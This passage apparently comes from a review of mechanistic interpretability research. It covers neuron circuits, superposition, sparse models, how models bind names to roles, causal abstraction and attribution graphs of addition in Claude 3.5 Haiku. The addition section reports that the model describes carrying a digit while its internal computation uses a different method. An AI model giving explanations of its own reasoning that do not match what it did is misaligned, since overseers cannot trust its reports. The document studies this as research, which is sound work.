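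When all but about 200 neurons were set to their average activations, the model still preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before. Without those 200, the preference nearly disappeared. This circuit of neurons was as compact as one made of sparse autoencoder features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier studies because those studies used the output of the MLP layer, where the matrix W₂ has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

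The count of 200 neurons is consistent with the 286,000 that the largest Gemma model needed. Arora and colleagues tested the model only on choosing between two forms of a verb, in sentences built from a few templates, whereas inneratom-ai required the model to preserve its predictions for any next token. Circuits were less compact when measured in connections rather than neurons. A circuit built from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons needed around 100,000 connections to keep 80 per cent of the effect.

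Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. But steering a group for the general idea of a state never changed the top answer. Because the 23 neurons were chosen for their meaningful descriptions, they are poor evidence of how readable the other 234 are.

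A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still have one consistent effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron didn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

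### Superposition between the neurons

Even if neurons are mostly readable, superposition might still exist elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models compress features in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. The residual stream needs compression more because it has fewer dimensions than a single MLP layer has neurons, yet it must carry information for every layer. She thinks overlapping directions everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the extra machinery to correct the errors probably wouldn't be worth it.

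Small errors add up quickly. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 10,000 neurons write to the stream with equal strength in random directions, a later neuron that reads just one of them receives noise of about √10,000 × 0.016 = 1.6 from the others, which is more than the signal of 1. The noise can be lower in real models, because a trained model's directions aren't random and many neurons write much more weakly than others. But the example shows why part of the problem would remain unsolved even if every neuron were perfectly readable.

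Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the opposite view, that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, depending on the context. They also point out that even perfect features would have to communicate through the narrow residual stream, which would produce interference weights (accidental connections between overlapping features). These weights would therefore remain even if Cammarata were right about every neuron.

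Toy models don't settle whether neurons compute in superposition either. Elhage and colleagues' 40-neuron layer approximated more absolute values than its neurons could compute separately. Another well-known toy model seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced that model's good performance to a noisy residual stream that mixes the inputs. A small network's surprisingly low loss can therefore have little to do with how it packs its computations.

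### Training with very few weights

Researchers can also make neurons easier to read by changing how a model learns. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made training less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

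For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. One of them decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
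2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value.
3. The last token has a constant positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the output.

With invented numbers for the text print('hello world, the head works like this:

| Token | Key: is it a quotation mark? | Value: which kind? | Attention from the last token |
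|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 1.7% |
| (' | 4 | −1 | 94.8% |
| hello | 0 | 0 | 1.7% |
| world | 0 | 0 | 1.7% |

The head's output is 0.948 × (−1) = −0.948, which favours a single mark. If the text had opened with a double mark, the output would have been +0.948. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues hope researchers can eventually find such circuits by reading the weights, without choosing a task first.

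Researchers used another circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Two brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correct predictions on new inputs like these are better evidence for an explanation than a clear diagram.

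The circuits may not be what the models actually use. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main results but also presented evidence that the circuits don't match the models' computations. The search for a small circuit selects for good performance on the task, so it could in principle assemble a working mechanism from parts that the intact model uses differently. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit severely damaged performance, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

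Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. As an alternative, they trained sparse models together with maps that translate to and from the activations of an existing dense model, but these results are preliminary.

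### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition takes an ordinary trained model and looks for units in its weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes to one direction. The pieces have to add up to the original matrix, and for any one input, the model should need only a few of them. For example, a layer with two inputs and two neurons might have the weights

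[1 1; 1 −1] = [1 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 −1]

where a semicolon separates the weights of the two neurons. The first piece reads the first input and the second piece reads the second. If the input is (3, 0), the second piece has no effect and can be removed. Both pieces use both neurons, so neither neuron on its own would be the right unit.

One of Linsefors's arguments uses results from VPD, Goodfire's version of this method, which found fewer active pieces in a model's MLP layers than there were neurons. If the layers did many more separate computations than they had neurons, one would expect more pieces. The argument depends on VPD separating computations correctly, though, because merging several into one piece would also give a low count.

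Single weights can also be interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found this for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models. It was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model, so the result may depend on the sparse models' unusual training.

Different parts of a network may need different units of analysis. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that no single tool will be best for all of them. He considers MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already, and expects parameter decomposition to be more useful for attention. For the residual stream, he favours methods that look for subspaces of several dimensions. In vision models, such a method represents a rabbit with a few dimensions instead of one, and places its ears and face in different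 parts of that subspace.

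## Binding names to roles and objects to places

A complete list of a model's active features or neurons can still leave out which items belong together. Suppose a model reads "The apple is in box F and the pear is in box X." Features for apple, pear, F and X would be just as active if the two fruits had changed places. To answer a question about the pear, the model must also represent which fruit is in which box, which is an example of the binding problem. The model has to solve this problem in its activations, because its weights can't record in advance where a fruit will be in a new text.

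### How GPT-2 picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described one of the first detailed circuits in a real language model, which handles a simpler task with names. GPT-2 small had to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name ("Mary") a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

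The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Two induction heads provide the same information by a different route, with help from previous-token heads.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John". Their output changes the queries of later heads so that these attend less to either "John".
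3. Three name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two negative name mover heads do the reverse of step 3, lowering the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the loss when the model is wrong.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It replaces a head's output with that head's output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people, but only on the direct route to one chosen destination. Ordinary activation patching changes everything that depends on the head. Patching the direct routes to the logits identified the name movers. Patching the direct routes to the name movers' queries identified the S-inhibition heads, and repeating the process led back to the duplicate token heads.

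Further experiments tested whether the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the word "John" or from the place where "John" first appeared. They do both, but the place matters more. Information about the place comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering the position in those heads' output did at least 88 per cent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while altering the name did less than 8 per cent as much. These heads pass on a pointer, which gives the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself.

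When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over their role. They added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while another mostly copied the wrong name. A possible cause of the backups is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

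With everything outside the circuit fixed at its average output, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so this result isn't enough to show that the circuit is complete. For a stricter test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the logit differences. These were similar when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The explanation also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task if all of them after the first are removed.

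Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, mentioning Mary twice should make it more likely to choose "John" wrongly. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" made the model rate "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

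GPT-2 can find "Mary" by elimination, without representing who went where with whom. Elimination doesn't work for the boxes, because the repeated word in "Which box is the pear in?" is "pear", and the model has to find the letter of the box that holds it.

### Tags that bound items share

One way to connect them is to give both the same tag. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the vector for each item:

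activation for the k-th fruit = f(fruit) + b(k)

activation for the k-th box = g(box) + c(k)

The vectors b(k) and c(k) are the fruit and box versions of tag k. "Apple" and "F" have tag 1, and "pear" and "X" have tag 2. The model finds the pear's box by selecting the box with the same tag.

If this is right, editing the tags alone should move the pear. Feng and Steinhardt tried this on LLaMA-30B, using sentences that say which country's capital each of two people lives in. They estimated c(2) − c(1) by averaging the difference between the second and first countries' activations over 500 samples. They added this vector to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. In the box example, the same edit would give "F" tag 2 and "X" tag 1, so the model should put the pear in box F.

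| Edit | Share of answers that still matched the text |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0–3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0–1% |
| Swap both | 97–99% |
| Swap both, using random vectors of the same size | 97–100% |

The third and fourth rows are the most convincing. Either swap alone reverses the answers, and making both restores them, as expected if the answers depend only on whether the tags match.

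Feng and Steinhardt also changed the position information attached to the stored activations, so that later parts of the model would process the two people as if they had swapped places in the text. The answers hardly changed. Tags may still be related to order, because the model assigns them as it processes the text, and tag 2 might mean "second".

Tags from one task also work in another. In a three-person version of the task, replacing the tags with ones from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for tags from the same task and 31 per cent, about chance, for random vectors. Every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families used tags like these, but on one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism to bind items.

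### Pointers that the model follows back

Matching tags explain how the model stores the pairs, but not how it gets from the question to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how it finds the answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds.

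They call the mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference, such as "second fruit". One copy, the address, is stored beside some information that may be needed later, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the place where the model needs the information. An attention head then uses the pointer as its query and the address as its key, and fetches the payload. For the question "Which box is the pear in?", two lookbacks would run in turn:

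1. The position of "X" holds the address "second fruit" with the payload "second box". The question mentions the pear, so the final token gets the pointer "second fruit". The first lookback fetches "second box".
2. "Second box" now serves as a pointer. It matches an address at the same position, where the payload is the letter itself. The second lookback fetches "X".

Swapping vectors between two runs can show whether the final token holds a pointer or the answer itself. The second run uses the text "The pear is in box Q and the apple is in box Z", with the same question. The answer is Q, and the pear's box is now the first. Copying the final token's vector from this run into the original one should make the model output "Q" if the vector contains the answer. If it contains the pointer "first box", the model should output "F", which is wrong for both texts.

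Prakash and colleagues saw both results, at different depths. When they patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model followed the pointer and named a drink that was wrong for both stories. When they patched beyond layer 56, it gave the second story's answer, so the model must fetch the answer between layers 52 and 56. Other swaps located the references to characters and containers at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34, and at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38.

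When a story stated that one character could see the other, a third lookback in layers 24 to 31 brought in information about the character being watched. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't establish exactly what this lookback fetched. Each test used 80 examples, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes.

### Longer lists need more than positions

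The eleventh and twelfth items in a list may be harder to tell apart than the first and second. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested models on lists of up to 20 groups and compared three ways of finding the answer to a question about one of the groups. A positional mechanism looks up the group by its place in the list. A lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the word in the question. A reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer word.

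On an ordinary prompt all three give the same answer, so the researchers designed a swap in which they disagree. Applied to fruit and boxes, it would look like this:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | apple in F | pear in X | plum in Q | fig in Z | Where is the fig? | Z |
| Other text | pear in F | apple in Q | plum in X | fig in Z | Where is the apple? | Q |

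Suppose we now copy the final token's vector from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The model should output "X" if the vector holds a position ("second"), "F" if it holds the word "apple", and "Q" if it holds a direct pointer to "Q".

The last result would also occur if the vector already contained the answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer didn't appear in the original. If the vector held only a pointer, the model couldn't use it to find that word in the original text. At this layer, the model didn't give the word. One layer later it did, so by then it had retrieved the answer.

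In nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, position worked well at both ends of a list. In the middle of a list of 20, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The two other mechanisms compensated, and their relative importance depended on word order. In "The apple is in box F", the position of "F" can store the word "apple", because attention gives each position access to earlier words. The model can therefore answer a question about the apple by finding "F" lexically. But the position of "apple" can't store "F", which comes later. To answer "What is in box F?", the model must first get a pointer to "apple" from somewhere else and then follow it.

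To combine the three, the researchers gave each group i a score:

score(i) = positional term, a bell curve centred on the position + lexical term, if i contains the word asked about + reflexive term, if i contains the word pointed to

Suppose the answer is in the tenth group, and the positional term gives groups 9, 10 and 11 scores of 0.8, 1 and 0.8. If these were the only options, a softmax would give the right group a probability of just 38 per cent. A lexical term of 3 would raise this to 92 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

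With fitted weights, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A purely positional rule that always picks one exact group scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. The extra mechanisms account for only part of the formula's improvement over that rule, because a positional term that was allowed to blur scored between 0.69 and 0.84 without them. The model's probabilities were averaged over 150 swaps for each combination of positions, so the formula may predict single prompts less well.

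The three accounts of binding are mostly compatible. Feng and Steinhardt's swaps show that a model binds pairs with matching tags, and Prakash and colleagues' swaps show that it follows a pointer before it has the answer. Both studies used very short lists, in which nearly every group is first or last. Position works best in those places, so the studies couldn't show how much else a model needs.

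### Learning to follow variable assignments

A computer program raises the same problem in a purer form, because a variable's name has no connection to its value. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs of 17 lines. The first 16 lines each set a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the network had to give the value of the variable named in the last line. If a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, then z is 8. The network had to trace as many as four such steps and ignore irrelevant lines.

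| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answered with a digit, but had no reliable way to choose it |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Mostly chose the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later over 99.9% | Followed the chain of assignments |

The middle strategy worked so often because the researchers favoured long chains when generating the programs, and long chains tend to start near the top.

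To trace the final method, they changed the number at the start of a chain and patched the resulting activations into the original run. In the example, the value 8 moves from line to line. The network fetches the value of b at the right-hand side of q = b, then the value of q at the right-hand side of z = q. Heads in layers 6 and 7 handled the first step, and heads in layers 7 to 9 handled the second and third. The network reuses one head in layer 8 for both of these later steps. For chains of four steps, patching could trace the number only part of the way.

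Names and values occupied separate parts of the residual stream. Wu and colleagues identified 10 directions that carried numerical values and 26 that carried variable names. Swapping only the value directions had the intended effect 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87 per cent of the time. The names work much like addresses in a computer's memory, and the values like the data stored at those addresses.

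The network kept part of its early strategy. When the answer was on the first line, it still sent that number straight to the end after the first layer, and it used the slower method only where this shortcut would fail. In modular addition, by contrast, weight decay removed the memorised solution once a general one had formed. A systematic method can form on top of a crude one without replacing it. Researchers who tested only programs with the answer on the first line would find only the shortcut.

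### Matching a program to a network

All these studies compare a network with a simple program, and causal abstraction makes the comparison precise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the method as a common language for the field and a safeguard against "just-so" stories, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

Comparing the program with the network starts with an alignment, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines as a mapping that gives each program variable its own group of network variables and leaves any others unused. The alignment also translates the state of each group into a value for its program variable. The program is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the intervention and then making it in the program.

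For the boxes, one program stores the position of the fruit in the list, and another stores its name. Both answer every ordinary question correctly, so the network's answers to those questions don't show which program matches its computation. If researchers replace the stored variable with its value from a run on a reordered list, the first program predicts "X" and the second predicts "F". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the program and the network give the same answer.

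A variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often transform the activation first, swap some of the transformed coordinates, and transform the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with some coordinates taken from φ(h₂))

Here h and h₂ are the activations from the two runs, and φ is a reversible map. A method called distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network's answers match the program's as often as possible. In the original version, φ is linear and can only rotate or reflect the space of activations.

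### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, almost any program matches almost any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it. A sufficiently powerful map can then create the match by doing the program's computation itself. It recovers the whole input from the activation, computes the program's answer, and writes in an activation that produces this answer.

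In their experiments, this happened even in networks that couldn't do the task. For the Mary and John sentences, they tested a simple program with one variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the program matched untrained Pythia models on up to 100 per cent of swaps, and it also matched trained models that were too small to have learned the task. With a linear map, agreement was close to perfect only in a fully trained model and rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

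An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks do. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seemed nonlinear until researchers relabelled the discs. But the curved surfaces that Sarfati and colleagues later found in Llama may be an exception. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that their own results favour linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes did better than the network itself, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

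*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations more strictly, allowing only linear maps that can't magnify their input. This would exclude readouts like the one from the belief-state network, which relied on a direction that varied by a billionth of a unit. Even with this limit, the same program and network can have more than one valid alignment.

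Testing a map on new material is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement was low. A map that captured the model's own variable should have worked on the second set too, since the order of two names doesn't depend on what they are.

The objection is weaker against the binding experiments than against causal abstraction in general. Gur-Arieh and colleagues swapped whole vectors, and Feng and Steinhardt added average differences, so neither study trained a map to produce the predicted answers. Prakash and colleagues trained a mask to select directions, but they got the same main results with whole vectors.

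### What an experiment entitles researchers to conclude

Even a swap with no trained map can support more than one explanation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out the inferences that lie between a measurement and a mechanism, drawing on similar problems in neuroscience. They begin with the measurement itself, because a different method may give a different picture. They then ask:

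1. whether neurons, features, circuits or something else are the right thing to study
2. whether the network uses the information that it represents
3. what a component does, beyond the fact that it matters
4. how the components depend on each other
5. which parts of the explanation stay the same in other conditions or other networks.

The third question is easy to skip. Zebra finches stop singing properly when scientists briefly silence one brain region, but the song recovers when they destroy the same region permanently. The sudden silencing makes the region look essential, but it also disrupts other regions that depend on it. GPT-2's backup heads cause the opposite mistake by making the name movers look unimportant. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component is supposed to perform, and predicting what should change and what should not. The pointer swap is a good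 example, because the predicted answer is wrong for both texts and few other explanations would predict it.

Answering the fourth question requires combining interventions. Mice prepare movements using a brain region that is present in both hemispheres. When researchers briefly silence the region on one side, its activity soon returns to the right pattern, but it doesn't when they silence both sides. Each side must therefore be able to restore the other. Removing GPT-2's name movers and backup heads separately and then together would test for the same kind of redundancy.

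Hu and colleagues propose a way to organise research but report no new experiments, and one study rarely answers all five questions. Research on binding shows why the fifth question matters. The positional explanation did well on lists of two or three groups but failed on lists of 20. More swaps of the same kind on the short lists would probably have kept confirming it.

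## Adding numbers and counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the binding experiments, researchers first guessed what the model stores, such as a position or a name, and then designed a swap to test the guess. An attribution graph traces the features behind one output on one prompt without needing such a guess, so it can reveal a step that nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic has applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it released in October 2024. Two of the most detailed results concern adding two-digit numbers and starting a new line before the text gets too wide.

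### From transcoders to an attribution graph

MLP layers used to make circuits of features hard to trace. A feature from a sparse autoencoder typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so it is hard to work out how one feature affects another across an MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this with transcoders, which take an MLP layer's input and predict its output using a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to whole models. They make an attribution graph in six steps:

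1. They train transcoders for all the MLP layers together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoders.
3. They choose a prompt, run the original model on it, and fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values from that run. They also add an error term wherever a transcoder's output differs from the original, so that the final output is exactly the same.
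4. They compute how much each active feature influences each later feature and the output.
5. They prune the graph, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.
6. They group similar features by hand, then change these groups in the original model to test whether the effects match the graph.

In symbols, the feature activations at layer ℓ and the predicted MLP output are

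aˡ = JumpReLU(Wₑˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ W_dᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, summed over layers k up to ℓ

where xˡ is the residual stream and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The training loss has the same two parts as a sparse autoencoder's. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

Step 3 makes the influences simple to calculate, because every path from one feature to the next is linear once attention and rescaling are fixed and the MLP layers are replaced. A feature's influence on a later feature is its activation times a weight, and the later feature's input is the sum of the influences on it. Suppose a feature for "6 + 9" receives 2 × 0.5 = 1 from a feature for numbers ending in 6, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from one for numbers ending in 9, and 0.3 from an error term. Its input is 2.5, of which 12 per cent is unexplained because it comes from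 the error term.

Real graphs have the same kind of gap. The transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. Error terms have no inputs, so a trace stops when it reaches one. When Ameisen and colleagues used jumbled letters to ask the model for malware, nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse.

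Fixing the attention patterns also limits the graph, which shows what an attention head moved but not why the head attended to that position. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but omits how the induction head matched the two occurrences of "Aunt".

A transcoder may also reproduce a layer's output through a different mechanism from the model's own. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across several layers. Cross-layer transcoders collapse such chains, which makes the graph easier to read but would misdescribe the model if it does work in stages. Ameisen and colleagues checked for such differences by making the same change in the original model and its transcoder-based replacement. The effects were similar one layer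 later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. Tests on the original model are therefore essential, and the most convincing ones change its answer in a way the graph predicts.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a range of behaviours. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including some on addition. As with modular addition, researchers can run the model on every problem of a given kind. The team recorded the features' activations at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they knew exactly which sums each one responded to.

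For "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main paths:

| | Size of the sum | Last digit of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the inputs | About 36, about 59 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Lookup features | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Features of the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Neither path gives the answer alone. But suppose the size path narrows the sum down to somewhere between 88 and 97. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the two together give 95. Any ten consecutive numbers would work equally well, which is why a rough estimate of the size is enough. (The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.)

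The lookup features are necessary because no single feature can detect a sum directly. Before the threshold, a feature's input is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second. The inputs for four small sums must therefore satisfy

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

since both sides add up the same four contributions. If a feature fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive (taking the threshold as zero), so the feature must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It can't respond only to sums of 5. A network can get round this by first detecting particular pairs of digits, and then combining the pairs that have the same total.

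Interventions confirmed that the paths are largely separate. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The model doesn't simply add the remaining digit to itself. Although 98 has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would have given 92.

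Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same two paths as before, and neither carries a 1. Carrying is unnecessary because the size path's estimate is already in the nineties. Nothing in training forces the model's explanation to match its method. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learned to add through whatever weight changes lowered the loss.

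The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that isn't written as a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, it helps the model predict the year as 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing it with the lookup feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so should end at minute 45. These cases are good evidence that the feature is a reusable part, because the model has to work out in quite different ways that it should add and which numbers to use.

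Features can also serve several purposes in one problem. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", but they also feed into features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, push the model towards the second use, and it answers 27.

### A helix or a bag of heuristics

Two studies of other language models reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In one, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that models place numbers on a helix and add them by rotation. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of two-number sums right. They describe the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix multiplied by a vector of nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The value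 a gives a line and each period gives a circle, so this helix has four circles instead of the usual one.

Adding 36 and 59 then works like the clock algorithm in the modular addition network, but with periods that suit decimal numbers:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
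| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

As in modular addition, a single wave would be unreliable. Period 100 puts neighbouring numbers only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° at period 10.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and patched in the activation that the helix formula predicts for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. On the final token, attention heads bring the two helices together, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the rotation that would make this a clock, so that step is still a hypothesis.

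In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for arithmetic, and 91 per cent of these fitted a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the answer is between 150 and 180, another because the first number is even, and each slightly raises the score of 158. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of memorised rules with no overall procedure.

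Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums to which that rule applies by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen from all the rules that apply to a given sum, brought accuracy close to zero. Removing random neurons from other rules did much less damage. On average, more neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their total support for the right answer was slightly weaker. The rules accumulated gradually during Pythia's training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

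Most of what the two findings establish is compatible, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents them as evidence for opposing views. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the space in which numbers lie, and Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons that take their input from it. A neuron whose input follows cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) fires most strongly when the sum ends in 5. It takes its input from one circle of the helix and also implements a rule about last digits. Many such neurons could together build the helix for the sum without any of them performing a complete rotation.

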